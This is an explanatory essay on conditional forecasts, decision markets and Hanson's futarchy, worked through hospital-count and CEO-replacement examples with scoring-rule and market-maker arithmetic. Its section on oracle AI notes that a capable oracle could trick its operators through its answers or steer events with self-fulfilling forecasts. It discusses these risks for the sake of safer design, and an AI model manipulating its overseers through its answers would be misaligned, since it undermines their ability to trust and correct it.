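# Conditional Forecasts and Decision Markets as a Source of Policy Advice

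## Why ask for predictions instead of advice

A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if a person or institution takes a particular option, such as how many people will be in hospital in March if the city closes its schools in January. These forecasts can serve as policy advice because someone choosing between options can compare the forecasts for each. Economists have developed the idea furthest in decision markets, where traders bet on what will follow each option, and in futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal to run a government on such bets. AI safety researchers came to a similar question when they asked how useful a very capable AI system could be if it only answered questions of fact.

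### Oracles and the factual-only filter

An oracle AI is an AI system that only answers questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who examined the design in 2012 with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in *Thinking inside the box*. They started from the premise that a superintelligent system with flawed goals would have great power over the future. Limiting the system to answering questions removes much of that power, but Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that a sufficiently knowledgeable oracle could still trick its operators through the content of its answers.

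Some designers would therefore also add a factual-only filter, a rule that lets the oracle answer questions about what is or will be the case but not questions about what should be done.

One reason for the filter is that predictions can be checked against what happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle is rewarded automatically for how well its answer matches the later outcome, so they allow only questions about outcomes that can be fully specified and later measured, such as a company's share price in three months. If an oracle instead recommends that a city close its schools, and the city does, no later measurement can settle whether it should have. People would have to judge the recommendation, and training a system on their judgments would reward it for recommending what they like to hear. Some predictions are hard to check too. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical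 treatment will work produces useful answers only if somebody tries the treatment in the cases used for grading.

Advice also depends on values. To say whether a city should close its schools, a system has to know how much a week of lessons matters compared with a hospital bed. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that it appears impossible to state formally how right behaviour differs from wrong without listing every case, much as it is hard to draft a law without loopholes. A system with slightly wrong values would give advice aimed at slightly wrong ends, and the listener would have trouble noticing, because a bare recommendation does not show which part of it rests on facts and which on values.

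A later design builds the distinction into the language people use to question the system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid statement as one that asserts something about the world that is either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" and "Yoshua prefers the color red" are valid, but "Red is the best color" is not. Contested moral claims enter the training data as records of what people said, such as the fact that a certain person said "torture is wrong," which holds whatever one thinks of torture.

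A philosopher who holds that moral statements are true or false can still accept the filter, even though it may discard real truths, if they doubt that this particular machine would get morality right. Bengio and colleagues do not deny that moral truths exist. They say only that their system has no guarantee of finding them, and they restrict their accuracy argument to claims with a determinate truth value.

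### What the filter stops and what gets past it

Suppose an infection is spreading through a city in winter, and the health board must decide by 10 January whether to close the schools for six weeks. The board has an oracle with a factual-only filter.

| Question | Does it pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should the board close the schools? | No | It asks what to do |
| Is closing the schools worth the lost lessons? | No | It asks for a weighing of harms |
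| How many patients will be in hospital on 1 March? | Yes | A count settles it |
| Will the board close the schools? | Yes | The board's decision settles it |
| If the board closes the schools, how many patients will be in hospital on 1 March? | Yes | A count settles it, if the schools close |
| What will the national medical association recommend? | Yes | A recommendation is an event |

The fifth question doesn't contain the word "should", but its answer, together with the answer to "and if the board keeps them open?", gives the board much of what it wanted. Suppose the oracle predicts 600 hospital patients if the schools close and 900 if they stay open. A board that cares only about hospital patients now has its recommendation. A board that also cares about schooling can ask about June reading scores under each option, and then has to decide for itself how many patients a drop in reading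 scores is worth. The board, not the oracle, makes the value judgements, first when it chooses what to ask about and again when it compares the answers.

The last question, about what an expert body will recommend, avoids the filter in a different way. The forecast is second-hand advice, so it reflects that body's values and mistakes.

Whether a conditional question evades the filter or serves its purpose depends on what the filter is for. If it is meant to guard against a system with the wrong values, conditional questions serve that purpose, because the board still weighs the outcomes. They do less to stop an oracle from steering events through its answers, because the board uses those answers directly to make a decision. Even a plain forecast can raise this problem. Rubi and Johannes's *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a trusted oracle whose stock market forecasts come true because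 people trade on them. A forecast of either rising or falling prices would prove correct, so accuracy is not enough to choose between them. Wanting the oracle to choose the one that is better for humanity raises the question of values again.

### Conditional probability and called-off bets

Forecasts of uncertain events come as probabilities. We can imagine 100 equally likely ways the winter could go and sort them by whether the board closes the schools and whether the hospitals overflow.

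| | Hospitals overflow | Hospitals cope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools close | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Schools stay open | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The probability of overflow is 40 in 100, or 0.40. The conditional probability of overflow given closure uses only the row in which the schools close: 10 out of 40, or 0.25. For open schools it is 30 out of 60, or 0.50. In symbols, with Y for the outcome and A for the option,

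P(Y | A) = P(Y and A) / P(A).

These figures describe the winters in which the board closes the schools, for whatever reason, and they may differ from the effect of closing the schools.

A prediction market is a betting exchange that people set up to get forecasts from its prices. A contract might pay $1 if the hospitals overflow and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% expects to gain 10 cents by buying the contract at 40 cents. Such purchases push the price up, and sales by traders who think the contract is overpriced push it down. As LessWrong's *Prediction market* explains, one can therefore read the current price as a probability.

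To get a conditional probability out of a market, one can use a called-off bet, in which the exchange refunds everybody if the condition does not occur. Hanson's example, in a web page dated 25 April 1996, was a bet on whether the United States would go to war, called off if Bill Clinton lost the coming election. In the school case, let the contract cost q dollars and pay $1 if the hospitals overflow, with a refund if the schools stay open. By the table, the buyer gains 1 − q in 10 winters out of 100, loses q in 30, and gets the money back in the other 60. The expected gain is

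0.10(1 − q) − 0.30q = 0.10 − 0.40q,

which is zero at q = 0.25, the conditional probability. The chance of closure has no effect on this break-even price as long as the odds of overflow within the "closed" row stay the same. It does affect how much a trader can expect to earn by correcting a wrong price. If the schools closed in only 4 winters out of 100, with overflow in one of them, the fair price would still be 25 cents, but the expected profit from any given mispricing would be a tenth as large.

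In *Policy Markets*, Hanson also described a way to avoid processing refunds. The exchange issues a separate ticket for each of the four cells of the table, which pays $1 if that outcome occurs. With the numbers above, the "closed and overflow" ticket is worth 10 cents, and the two "closed" tickets together are worth 40. Instead of using cash, a trader buys the "closed and overflow" ticket with a quarter of a pair of "closed" tickets. If the schools stay open, everything traded is worthless, so the bet is cancelled without a refund. The exchange rate of 10 to 40, or 25%, is again the probability of overflow if the schools close.

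### Paying a single forecaster to be honest

An oracle or a lone expert has nobody to trade with, so a formula has to set the payment. The obvious formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability 0.6, and the penalty is the distance between the announced probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) shows that the average penalty is 0.48 for an honest report but 0.47 for announcing 0.65. Announcing certainty lowers it further. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example with another faulty formula, in which a weather forecaster who is 70% confident raises the expected score from 0.54 to 0.7 by claiming certainty.

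A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. The best-known one is the quadratic rule, or Brier score, which squares the distance. If x is the announced probability, the penalty is (1 − x)² when the event happens and x² when it does not. For the forecaster who believes 0.6:

| Announced probability | Expected penalty, quadratic rule | Expected penalty, plain distance |
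|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.65 | 0.2425 | 0.47 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Honesty is cheapest in the middle column, and a line of algebra shows that this holds for every belief p:

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

The forecaster has no control over the first term on the right. The second is the squared difference between x and p, which is zero only when x = p. The same idea works for quantities. Armstrong and O'Rourke reward their oracle with minus the squared error of its estimate, so it maximizes its expected reward by reporting the expected value of the quantity. For example, it would answer a question about the number of hospital patients with the expected number.

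*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the rule to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". John McCarthy gave the general condition in 1956. Public forecasting tournaments such as Metaculus and Good Judgement Open still use rules of this family.

The algebra holds p fixed while x varies, so it assumes that the announcement does not change the chance of the event. A conditional forecast adds a complication, because the board can score the forecast for closed schools only if it closes them, and the forecast may influence that decision.

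### Where the idea came from

Hanson's page of April 1996 already made the central proposal of creating markets specifically to get policy information from their prices. *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (Berg and Rietz, 2003) describes markets at the University of Iowa, also in 1996, that priced each party's share of the presidential vote conditional on who won the Republican nomination. Hanson's article "Decision Markets" appeared in 1999, and a talk that October, *Decision Markets* (Hanson, 1999), used expected crime conditional on gun control as an example. A decision market, as the term is now used, is a set of conditional prediction markets, one for each option. The decision maker either uses the prices as advice or lets a rule choose based on them.

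Thirty years later, in *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson described the invention as a combination of two older ideas, that speculative markets are good at pooling information and that information is valuable mainly when it informs a decision. *Issues In Information Market Design* adds that the cost of running markets depends more on how many questions they cover than on which ones, so it makes sense to ask about important outcomes conditional on big decisions.

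*Futarchy* (Hanson, 2000) applied this to government, proposing that citizens vote on values and bet on beliefs. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it. A proposal would become law when market prices clearly showed that it was expected to increase welfare. Hanson argued that governments adopt harmful policies even when somebody knew better beforehand, and that experts put in charge would be tempted to serve themselves. As evidence that markets could do better, the paper cited racetrack odds that beat racetrack experts and internal markets that beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. Those markets were on plain events, so their record does not by itself show that conditional prices are as good. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) worked through thirty-three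 design issues. The blockchain project Ethereum (2014) later discussed futarchy on its blog among new ways to govern large groups of people.

Hanson worried that people with knowledge go unheard, whereas researchers studying oracle AI worried that a system that knows a great deal may have the wrong goals. Both lines of work led to conditional forecasts. The "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 is meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it, and its basic output is a conditional probability. One of its intended uses is as a guardrail on other AI systems. It estimates the probability of harm from an action that another system proposes, and the action goes ahead only if the risk is tolerable. Like a decision market, this guardrail combines a conditional forecast with a decision rule.

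### From the question to the world's reaction

The health board must first replace "Should we close the schools?" with a question about an outcome measure, such as the number of hospital patients on 1 March. The board will later use this measure to score the forecasts and compare the options. Someone then draws up the menu, the list of options for which the board requests forecasts. The options might be to close all schools, close only the upper years, or keep everything open. An option that isn't on the menu gets no forecast.

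Next, an oracle, a panel or a market supplies a forecast for each option. The forecasters need to know in advance how their payment will depend on the March count, because that determines whether honest forecasting is profitable. The board may then follow a fixed decision rule, such as "take the option with the fewest expected patients", or treat the forecasts as one consideration among several. The city reacts to the decision, and to the forecasts if they are public. An alarming forecast in January may persuade some parents to keep their children at home whatever the board decides, and the count on 1 March will then be partly a result of the forecast.

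## Turning a policy question into conditional forecasts

To get questions that forecasters can answer, the health board has to break "should we close the schools?" into parts, and each part involves a choice.

### From one question to six forecasts

The board first lists its three options: close all schools for six weeks, close only the upper years, or keep everything open. An outsider must be able to tell afterwards which option the board took. If the board closes all schools but reopens them after ten days, someone has to rule on whether that counts as the first option. Hanson suggests treating proposals like contracts, which can name an arbitrator to settle such disputes. If the wording is vague, forecasters have to average over the likely interpretations.

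The board next chooses which outcomes to forecast. It cares about illness and schooling, so it picks the number of patients in hospital with the infection and the number of pupils below the city's reading standard. Each outcome needs a horizon, the date on which the board will measure it, and a resolution source, the published record that everyone agrees to accept. The board chooses the hospital authority's count on 1 March and the results of the June reading test. The resolution source must be available whichever option the board takes. If closing the schools would also cancel the reading test, nobody could score the forecast for closed schools.

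The board then asks for one forecast for each option and outcome, six in all.

| Option | Expected hospital patients, 1 March | Expected pupils below the reading standard, June |
|---|---|---|
| Close all schools | 600 | 5,200 |
| Close the upper years | 720 | 4,300 |
| Keep everything open | 900 | 4,000 |

To combine the columns, the board needs weights that express how much each outcome matters. For an option a, outcomes Y₁, Y₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the score is

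S(a) = Σⱼ wⱼ E[Yⱼ | a],

where E[Yⱼ | a] is the expected value of outcome j if the board takes option a. Both outcomes here are harms, so the lowest score is best. If one hospital patient matters as much as ten pupils below the standard, closing all schools scores 10 × 600 + 5,200 = 11,200.

| Option | Score if a patient counts as 10 pupils | Score if a patient counts as 1 pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Close all schools | 11,200 | 5,800 |
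| Close the upper years | 11,500 | 5,020 |
| Keep everything open | 13,000 | 4,900 |

Changing the weight given to a patient relative to a pupil can reverse the whole ranking, even though all six forecasts stay the same. Closing all schools is best if a patient counts for more than 7.5 pupils, keeping them open is best if a patient counts for fewer than about 1.7, and closing the upper years is best in between. Two board members who put the weight at 3 and at 6 would therefore both choose to close the upper years.

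The board could instead use a single outcome measure, as futarchy does. It would define the measure as the weighted sum and ask for one forecast of it per option. The answers would be the same, because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. But the board would have to settle the weights before the forecasting began, since forecasters need to know what they are betting on. With separate forecasts, it could try different weights afterwards.

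### What the score leaves out

An expected value doesn't show how much risk an option carries. Suppose one option almost certainly leads to 600 patients, and another leads to 300 or 900 with equal probability. Both have an expected value of 600, but a city with 800 hospital beds has good reason to prefer the first. The board could instead ask for the expected number of patients without a bed, and the forecasts would then be 0 for the first option and 50 for the second.

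Setting a target can make the problem worse. If the board wants fewer than 350 patients and picks the option most likely to meet that target, it will choose the gamble, which has a 50% chance, over the safe option, which has no chance, even if every member preferred the safe option. Ambitious targets favour options with a wide spread of possible results (high variance).

One remedy is to score outcomes on a curved scale. The simplest welfare measure Hanson proposes uses the square root of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces. A guaranteed GDP of 100 scores 10. An even gamble between 64 and 144 has an average GDP of 104, but its expected score is also 10, the average of the square roots 8 and 12. The extra 4 in average GDP just offsets the risk. A different curve would give risk a different weight, so choosing the curve is another value judgement.

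The same arithmetic can account for how benefits are distributed. A total of 600 patients does not show whether most of them come from the poorest districts. Hanson's next version adds up the square roots of the GDP of separate groups, which a legislature might define by region, ethnicity, age or income. Two groups producing 64 and 144 then score 20, the same as two groups producing 100 each, although the unequal country produces 8 more in total. Hanson notes that varying the groups' weights could lead to affirmative action or to discrimination, and traders could forecast either measure equally well.

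Duties and rights are harder to include in a measure of outcomes. Hanson suggests counting violations of basic rights and giving them a large negative weight. This suits someone who wants as few violations as possible, but not someone who thinks a government must never imprison an innocent person, because the count favours imprisoning one to prevent two other wrongful imprisonments. Hanson observes in *What Is Liberal Futarchy?* that the obvious way to minimize violations is to have "zero people doing nothing". He also suggests letting courts reject policies that violate constitutional rights. This is closer to how many people think about duties, but the court then makes the judgement without using the forecasts.

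An outcome measure leaves out anything that happens after its horizon. A pupil who falls behind in reading may earn less at forty, and the June test reflects that loss only to the extent that its scores predict it. Hanson's first welfare measure avoids a cut-off by averaging over the indefinite future, with a discount of a few percent a year. At 3%, a loss a century away has about a twentieth of the weight of the same loss today. But agencies would have to keep measuring welfare forever under every definition the country had ever used. Hanson therefore offers an alternative that averages welfare over the next twenty years and adds a term for welfare as the country officially defines it by then.

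Forecasting that far ahead is hard. In *Hewitt on Futarchy*, Hanson quotes the critic Paul Hewitt, who doubted that a market could accurately predict a measure built on twenty or more years of future statistics. When another critic, Sunil Suri, raised a similar objection, Hanson answered in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* that anyone who judges policies by their long-term consequences has to estimate those consequences somehow. That is a fair defence of futarchy against its rivals, but the board still faces a trade-off, because forecasts over a shorter horizon are usually more accurate but cover less of what it cares about.

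Some outcomes, such as the destruction of all intelligent life, would leave nobody to pay the bets. Hanson suggests including in the measure later estimates of how likely such a disaster had been.

The scores also leave out options that nobody listed, such as air filters for classrooms, even if they would have beaten all three.

### Hanson's measure of national welfare

Futarchy leaves the weights to the elected representatives who define the welfare measure. With W for measured welfare on a scale from 0 to 1, N for a new policy and Q for the status quo, the market has to estimate clearly that

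E[W | N] > E[W | Q].

On the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2023, Hanson described democracy as two joined systems, one for combining values and one for combining information, and said he wanted to replace only the second.

Hanson calls the measure GDP+, because representatives could start from GDP and add things like lifespan, leisure, environmental quality and happiness. In *Reply to Moldbug*, he compares this to forecasting a firm's profits or stock price instead of its revenue. Representatives would also have to decide who counts. In his example, he gives a 10% weight to any person anywhere and 50% to allies, possible children and likely migrants.

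Hanson's most detailed example concerns a central bank. For each of the next forty quarters, the measure takes GDP growth and subtracts unemployment, inflation and the size of any change in the bank's own settings, such as its interest rate. Hanson chose monetary policy because specialists largely agree on what they want from it and disagree mainly about how to get it. Even so, equal weights would make a point of unemployment as bad as a point of inflation. The last term penalizes the bank for changing its settings, whatever the change achieves, so the measure scores the policy itself as well as its results.

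To build a broader measure, legislators would start with something like GDP and vote on amendments. Supporters of an amendment would point to real or hypothetical choices that the new definition gets right and the old one gets wrong, and opponents would look for the reverse. In *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, Hanson lists alternatives:

- Let people trade citizenships, and add up the market value of all citizenships, real estate and other national assets.
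- Repeatedly show a random citizen two packages of outcomes, ask which is better, and fit a formula to the answers.
- Have every citizen submit a welfare formula, and combine them.
- Have every citizen rate their year from 0 to 1, and add up the ratings. This idea comes from the cryptographer Ralph Merkle.

Each of these measures also requires deciding what to leave out. Hanson points out in *What Is Liberal Futarchy?* that market prices discount future returns so heavily that later generations soon hardly matter. He would rather put a large weight on a distant goal such as a million people living in space. Merkle's ratings have a problem that the statistician Andrew Gelman raised in *Questions about Futarchy* (2005). If a survey affects policy, people who oppose the government may protest by saying they are unhappy. Gelman mentions that Joe Bafumi found this pattern in people's reports about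 their own finances. GDP is harder to manipulate in this way, but it leaves out much of what people want from life.

Gelman also asked how futarchy would choose which of perhaps millions of possible policies to evaluate. Hanson had proposed a fee of $100,000 per proposal, which Gelman thought would shut many people out. He also asked which proposal would become law if markets approved two that conflict. In a comment under the post, Hanson replied that the simplest approach is to implement whichever reaches the threshold first, and that traders could then consider whether to cancel it or approve related proposals.

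In the school example, with a patient counting as ten pupils, a proposal to close the upper years would pass if it came first, because 11,500 beats the status quo's 13,000. Full closure would then beat that with 11,200. The city ends up with the same policy in either order, provided it can switch cheaply. If the first proposal had been to sell the school buildings, a better proposal might have come too late.

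One city's school closures would hardly move a national measure. For small decisions like these, Hanson proposes that the national market approve a general policy of letting local markets use a narrower measure, such as regional welfare. Traders in the national market would then forecast which local measure, if used, would most improve the national one.

### Whether values and beliefs come apart

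The economist Tyler Cowen, a colleague of Hanson's, objected in *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007), "I don't think values and beliefs can be so easily separated." Cowen also thought that democracy matters less for finding the best policies than for letting people express themselves and keeping up public morale and cohesion. Hanson replied that he agreed about these other functions and had never said values and beliefs were easy to separate.

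One difficulty is that learning facts can change people's values. A 2007 post on Econlib, an economics website, gives the example of students who believe that nobody should put a price on human life, then abandon that belief after studying health economics. *Human decision processes are not well factored*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues more generally that people do not keep their values, their picture of the world and their way of making decisions separate. They can work out a locally consistent set of each, but it takes time and effort.

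People also value things as means to something else, often without noticing. A voter who wants more spending on hospitals probably wants better health, and whether the spending would improve health is a factual question. If the legislature puts hospital spending into the welfare measure, it has already assumed that it would. Traders who know that the extra money will not improve anyone's health would still have to forecast a rise in measured welfare. The division of labour between voters and markets works only if voters choose ends they want for their own sake, and to tell those ends from means, voters need some of the knowledge that the markets were supposed to supply.

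Hanson proposes a partial remedy for flaws of this kind. A second market would estimate welfare as the country will define it later, perhaps in a year, and could veto a policy that looked harmful by that definition. If traders expected legislators to remove hospital spending from the definition because it was a poor proxy, they could block the policy in the meantime. But they would then be betting on representatives' future values as well as the effects of policies.

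The law professor Michael Abramowicz proposed a "predictocracy", in which markets forecast how people will later judge a policy as a whole, so nobody needs a formula for welfare. He worried that a legislature might write a bad formula. Hanson answered that people also make errors about values when they judge individual cases, and that a formula may smooth these errors out. He compares this to drawing a curve through scattered data points, where the curve should be simpler if the data are noisier. If one market forecast that a policy would raise measured welfare and another that people would later regret it, Abramowicz would suspect the measure, while Hanson would suspect that the people judging had missed some of the policy's effects.

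Hanson concludes in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* that, compared with Abramowicz's scheme, futarchy risks slightly more error about values in exchange for far less error about consequences. This is his judgement, since nobody has run a government either way and neither error has been measured. The smoothing argument also works only if people's errors of judgement are scattered in different directions. If a legislature consistently overlooks the interests of some group, a simple formula will leave them out too.

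Suri asked whether a country could agree on one value to pursue, and Hanson replied that consistent choices require a single scale for comparing everything. The theory he relies on describes one decision maker with settled preferences. It doesn't provide a scale for a city whose residents disagree, or a way to set the weights. Hanson's more modest reply is that futarchy need not improve how people choose values, as long as it doesn't make that worse. In *Futarchy Futurism*, he expects arguments about facts to lose prestige and public debate to turn to which measurable outcomes people want. Lobbyists would presumably shift their efforts to influencing the choice of outcomes as well.

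### Value judgements in the wording

A legislature that wanted a particular road could include a large bonus for building it in the welfare measure. Hanson recognizes that traders would then have to agree that the road raises welfare. Courts could forbid such bonuses, much as they stop tax laws from singling out one person, and the public might consider them scandalous. At worst, he writes, the country would return to something like ordinary democracy.

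The line is harder to draw when the term is reasonable. Many parents would want the board to count the days on which all schools are open, but including that count comes close to voting for one of the options. Even choosing an outcome that looks purely factual involves deciding whose losses matter.

| Outcome measure | Judgement in the wording |
|---|---|
| Hospital patients on 1 March | People who die at home count for nothing |
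| Deaths by 1 June | Every death counts the same |
| Years of life lost by 1 June | A death at 15 counts for more than a death at 80 |
| Avoidable deaths by 1 June | Somebody has to decide what the city could reasonably have prevented |
| Days on which all schools are open | Keeping the schools open is good in itself |

Suppose that closing the schools would prevent 20 deaths among people with about 8 years left to live, but lead to 4 additional deaths among teenagers with about 65 years left. Closure would save 16 lives on net but lose about 100 years of life, since it would save 160 years and lose 260. Even with perfect forecasts, the board would get opposite recommendations depending on whether it asked about deaths or years of life.

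A filter that allows only factual questions would stop the board from asking which of these measures it should use. The board could instead ask which measure its members will say, a year from now, they wish they had chosen. The filter would allow that question, and the answer would depend on what the members come to value by then.

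## How a decision market produces a recommendation

Once an organisation has fixed its options and its outcome measure, it can open a market to get the forecasts. Hanson's example since 1996 has been a company deciding whether to keep its chief executive. In *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down* he argued that unaccountable chief executives do not know when to leave, and that the directors who should tell them often owe their seats to those executives.

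### From one dollar to a decision

Suppose the board will vote on 31 March on whether to keep or replace the chief executive. The shares trade at about $100, and the outcome measure is whether they close above $100 on 30 September. On 1 January an exchange opens trading in four contracts, one for each combination of decision and outcome. Each contract pays $1 if its combination occurs. Exactly one of the four will pay, so the exchange takes no risk by selling or buying back a full set for $1.

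Traders then buy and sell the contracts separately. By late March the prices are:

| | Shares above $100 | Shares at $100 or below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board keeps the chief executive | 32 cents | 48 cents | 80 cents |
| Board replaces the chief executive | 11 cents | 9 cents | 20 cents |

The totals show that traders put the chance of a replacement at 20%. Dividing within each row gives the conditional forecasts:

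P(above | replace) = 0.11 / 0.20 = 0.55

P(above | keep) = 0.32 / 0.80 = 0.40

A trader who thinks 55% is too low can bet on that without also betting on whether the board will replace the chief executive. She deposits $100 and receives 100 "keep" dollars, which pay out only if the board keeps the chief executive, and 100 "replace" dollars, which pay out only if it doesn't. She then trades 55 of the "replace" dollars for 100 contracts on "replace and above".

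| What happens | She receives | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| The board keeps the chief executive | $100 | 0 |
| The board replaces, shares above $100 | $45 + $100 = $145 | +$45 |
| The board replaces, shares at $100 or below | $45 | −$55 |

The board now applies its decision rule. The simplest rule is to always choose the option with the highest predicted chance of the desired outcome, which *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) calls the MAX rule. This board is more cautious and replaces the chief executive only if the price for replacing is at least 5 cents higher than the price for keeping. The gap is 15 cents, so the board votes to replace.

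All the "keep" contracts become worthless, and anyone who bet only on what would happen if the chief executive stayed gets their stake back because they still hold their "replace" dollars. The "replace" contracts go on trading as an ordinary prediction market until 30 September. If the shares close at $94 that day, "replace and below" pays $1 and the trader loses her $55. That result doesn't show that the board chose badly, since market prices implied a 45% chance of it and nobody will find out how the shares would have done under the old chief executive.

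The board has to word the options carefully because it can later reconsider a decision to keep the chief executive. FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* points out that a forecaster who thinks a replacement would greatly help a company might still predict almost the same result for both options if they expect the board to dismiss the chief executive at the next meeting anyway.

In Hanson's original version, people would trade the company's actual shares for cash, rather than separate contracts for high and low prices, and the exchange would cancel the trades if the chief executive did not step down within a year. The price would estimate the company's value under someone else, which is more informative than a yes-or-no forecast. Hanson proposed comparing it with the ordinary share price, but this understates the difference a replacement would make. Suppose the shares would be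 worth $110 after a replacement and $100 otherwise. If traders see a 20% chance of a replacement, the ordinary price is $102, and the gap between the two prices is $8 instead of $10. At a 90% chance, the ordinary price is $109 and the gap is only $1. Twelve years later, in *If I Had A Million*, Hanson proposed two markets for each large firm, one conditional on the chief executive leaving and one on the chief executive staying, which avoids this problem.

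### A market maker that always trades

The trader who wanted 100 contracts needed somebody to sell them, and in a small market there may be nobody. Hanson notes in *Conditional Markets* that anyone who leaves an offer standing risks having it accepted by someone who knows more, and that people who expect few traders do not bother to make offers, which makes trades even harder to find. His solution was an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, with a sponsor who covers its losses.

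The design in Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, starts from a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic rule pays a forecaster b ln r, where r is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred and b is a number that sets the stakes. Hanson lets anyone replace the current forecast with their own, as long as they pay off the previous forecaster. Someone who moves the probability of the eventual outcome from r to r′ therefore receives

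b ln r′ − b ln r = b ln(r′ / r),

which is positive if they raised it and negative if they lowered it. When many people do this in turn, the terms in the middle cancel. The sponsor pays only for the total improvement between the first forecast and the last, however many people contributed.

Most traders would rather buy contracts than submit probabilities, and the same rule works in that form. Let qᵢ be the number of contracts on outcome i that the program has sold. It keeps a running total, the cost function

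C(q) = b ln Σⱼ exp(qⱼ / b),

and charges each trader the amount by which their purchase raises C. The price of a very small purchase is the slope of this function:

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ / b) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ / b).

The prices always add up to $1. Taking logarithms of the price formula gives b ln pᵢ = qᵢ − C(q), so a trader's profit on the contracts equals the change in the logarithmic score.

Suppose the board sponsors a called-off market on whether the shares will be above $100 if it replaces the chief executive, with b = 1,000. Before anyone trades, C is 1,000 × ln 2 = $693.15 and both contracts cost 50 cents. A trader buys 200 "above" contracts. This raises C to 1,000 × ln(e^0.2 + 1) = $798.14, so she pays $104.99, or about 52.5 cents each. The price of an "above" contract is now e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + 1), or about 55 cents. If the board replaces the chief executive, she gains $95.01 if the shares end above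 $100 and loses $104.99 if they don't. If the board keeps the chief executive, she gets her $104.99 back. A trader with the opposite opinion would buy "below" contracts.

The sponsor of this market can lose at most 1,000 × ln 2, or $693. Choosing b means choosing how much to pay for information, hence the title of the paper *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* (LMSR is the usual abbreviation for Hanson's rule). With b at 10,000 instead of 1,000, the same purchase would move the price by only half a cent, and a trader who correctly moved it from 50 to 55 cents would expect to earn ten times as much.

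### Called-off bets or one joint market

The company could run two called-off markets, one for each option, or a joint market in all four contracts. A trader betting only on the effect of a replacement can get the same payoffs from either design, but the two designs treat profits made before the vote differently.

*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (Bolton Bailey, 2025) gives an example that also applies to the company. A trader buys 100 contracts on "above if replaced" at 50 cents and sells them at 75 cents, gaining $25. In a called-off market, the exchange can't let her withdraw that $25, because it will have to take the money back if the board keeps the chief executive. In the joint market, she makes the equivalent trades with the four contracts. She pays in $75 altogether, redeems 75 full sets for $75, and is left with 25 "replace" dollars. At a 20% chance of replacement,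 she can sell these immediately for $5, or keep them and receive $25 if the chief executive is replaced.

The joint market also has a public price for the decision itself. A shareholder who would suffer from a bad succession can buy "replace and below" as insurance, without betting on anything else. Bailey acknowledges that when everyone can see that an option has little chance, fewer people may trade on what would follow it.

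A bet on the share price given a replacement provides no information about whether a replacement will occur, so it should not change the market's probability of one. Hanson proved that only the logarithmic rule guarantees this when there are three or more possible outcomes. If such a bet raises P(above | replace) from 0.55 to 0.65, the two "replace" contracts move from 11 and 9 cents to 13 and 7, still totaling 20, and the "keep" contracts do not move.

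Each yes-or-no question added to a joint market doubles the number of combinations of answers, so ten questions have 1,024. With even starting odds, the sponsor's maximum loss on all the combinations is b ln 1,024, the same as the total for ten separate markets at b ln 2 each. The sponsor gets every conditional forecast among the ten questions at no extra subsidy, although Hanson warns that computing all the price updates can become impractical.

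### Advisory and binding prices

In the 1996 proposal the prices were advisory. The board could ignore them even if the shares traded consistently and significantly higher in the "steps down" market, though Hanson thought directors who did so would have more reason to fear a lawsuit.

In a binding market, the prices determine the decision. Hanson's example is an imaginary company, OldTek, whose charter sets a rule based on two prices in the last week of each quarter. One is the bid in the "dismissed" market, the most anyone offers to pay for a share if the chief executive is dismissed. The other is the ask in the "kept" market, the least anyone would accept for a share if the chief executive stays. If the bid is above the ask for 90% of the week, the board must dismiss the chief executive within the next quarter. Futarchy applies the same idea to laws.

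A board that treats market prices only as advice can also use information that traders lack, such as the state of a secret merger negotiation, and consider things the share price does not reflect. But traders then have to guess how the board will decide and what it might know. A rule that binds the board to follow the prices removes much of that guesswork, though it does not guarantee that the prices are unbiased. It also gives everyone with an interest in the decision a reason to move the prices.

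Moving a price briefly can be cheap. In the sponsored market above, $105 was enough to shift it by 5 cents, and a chief executive could easily spend that a minute before the vote. Binding rules therefore usually average prices over a window. If each price is weighted by how long it lasted, pushing the price up by 20 cents for the last ten minutes of a week raises the week's average by only about 0.02 cents. To change the decision, a manipulator would have to hold the price up for days while other traders sold to them. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* describes this kind of time-weighted average on MetaDAO, a platform for blockchain organisations, with a proposal that set its threshold at 3%.

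An averaged price is slower to reflect news. Suppose the "replace" price stands at 35 cents for six days and jumps to 56 on the seventh, when traders learn that an excellent successor is available. The average is 38 cents. If the "keep" price has held steady at 40, the chief executive stays under the rule, even though "replace" is now trading 16 cents higher than "keep".

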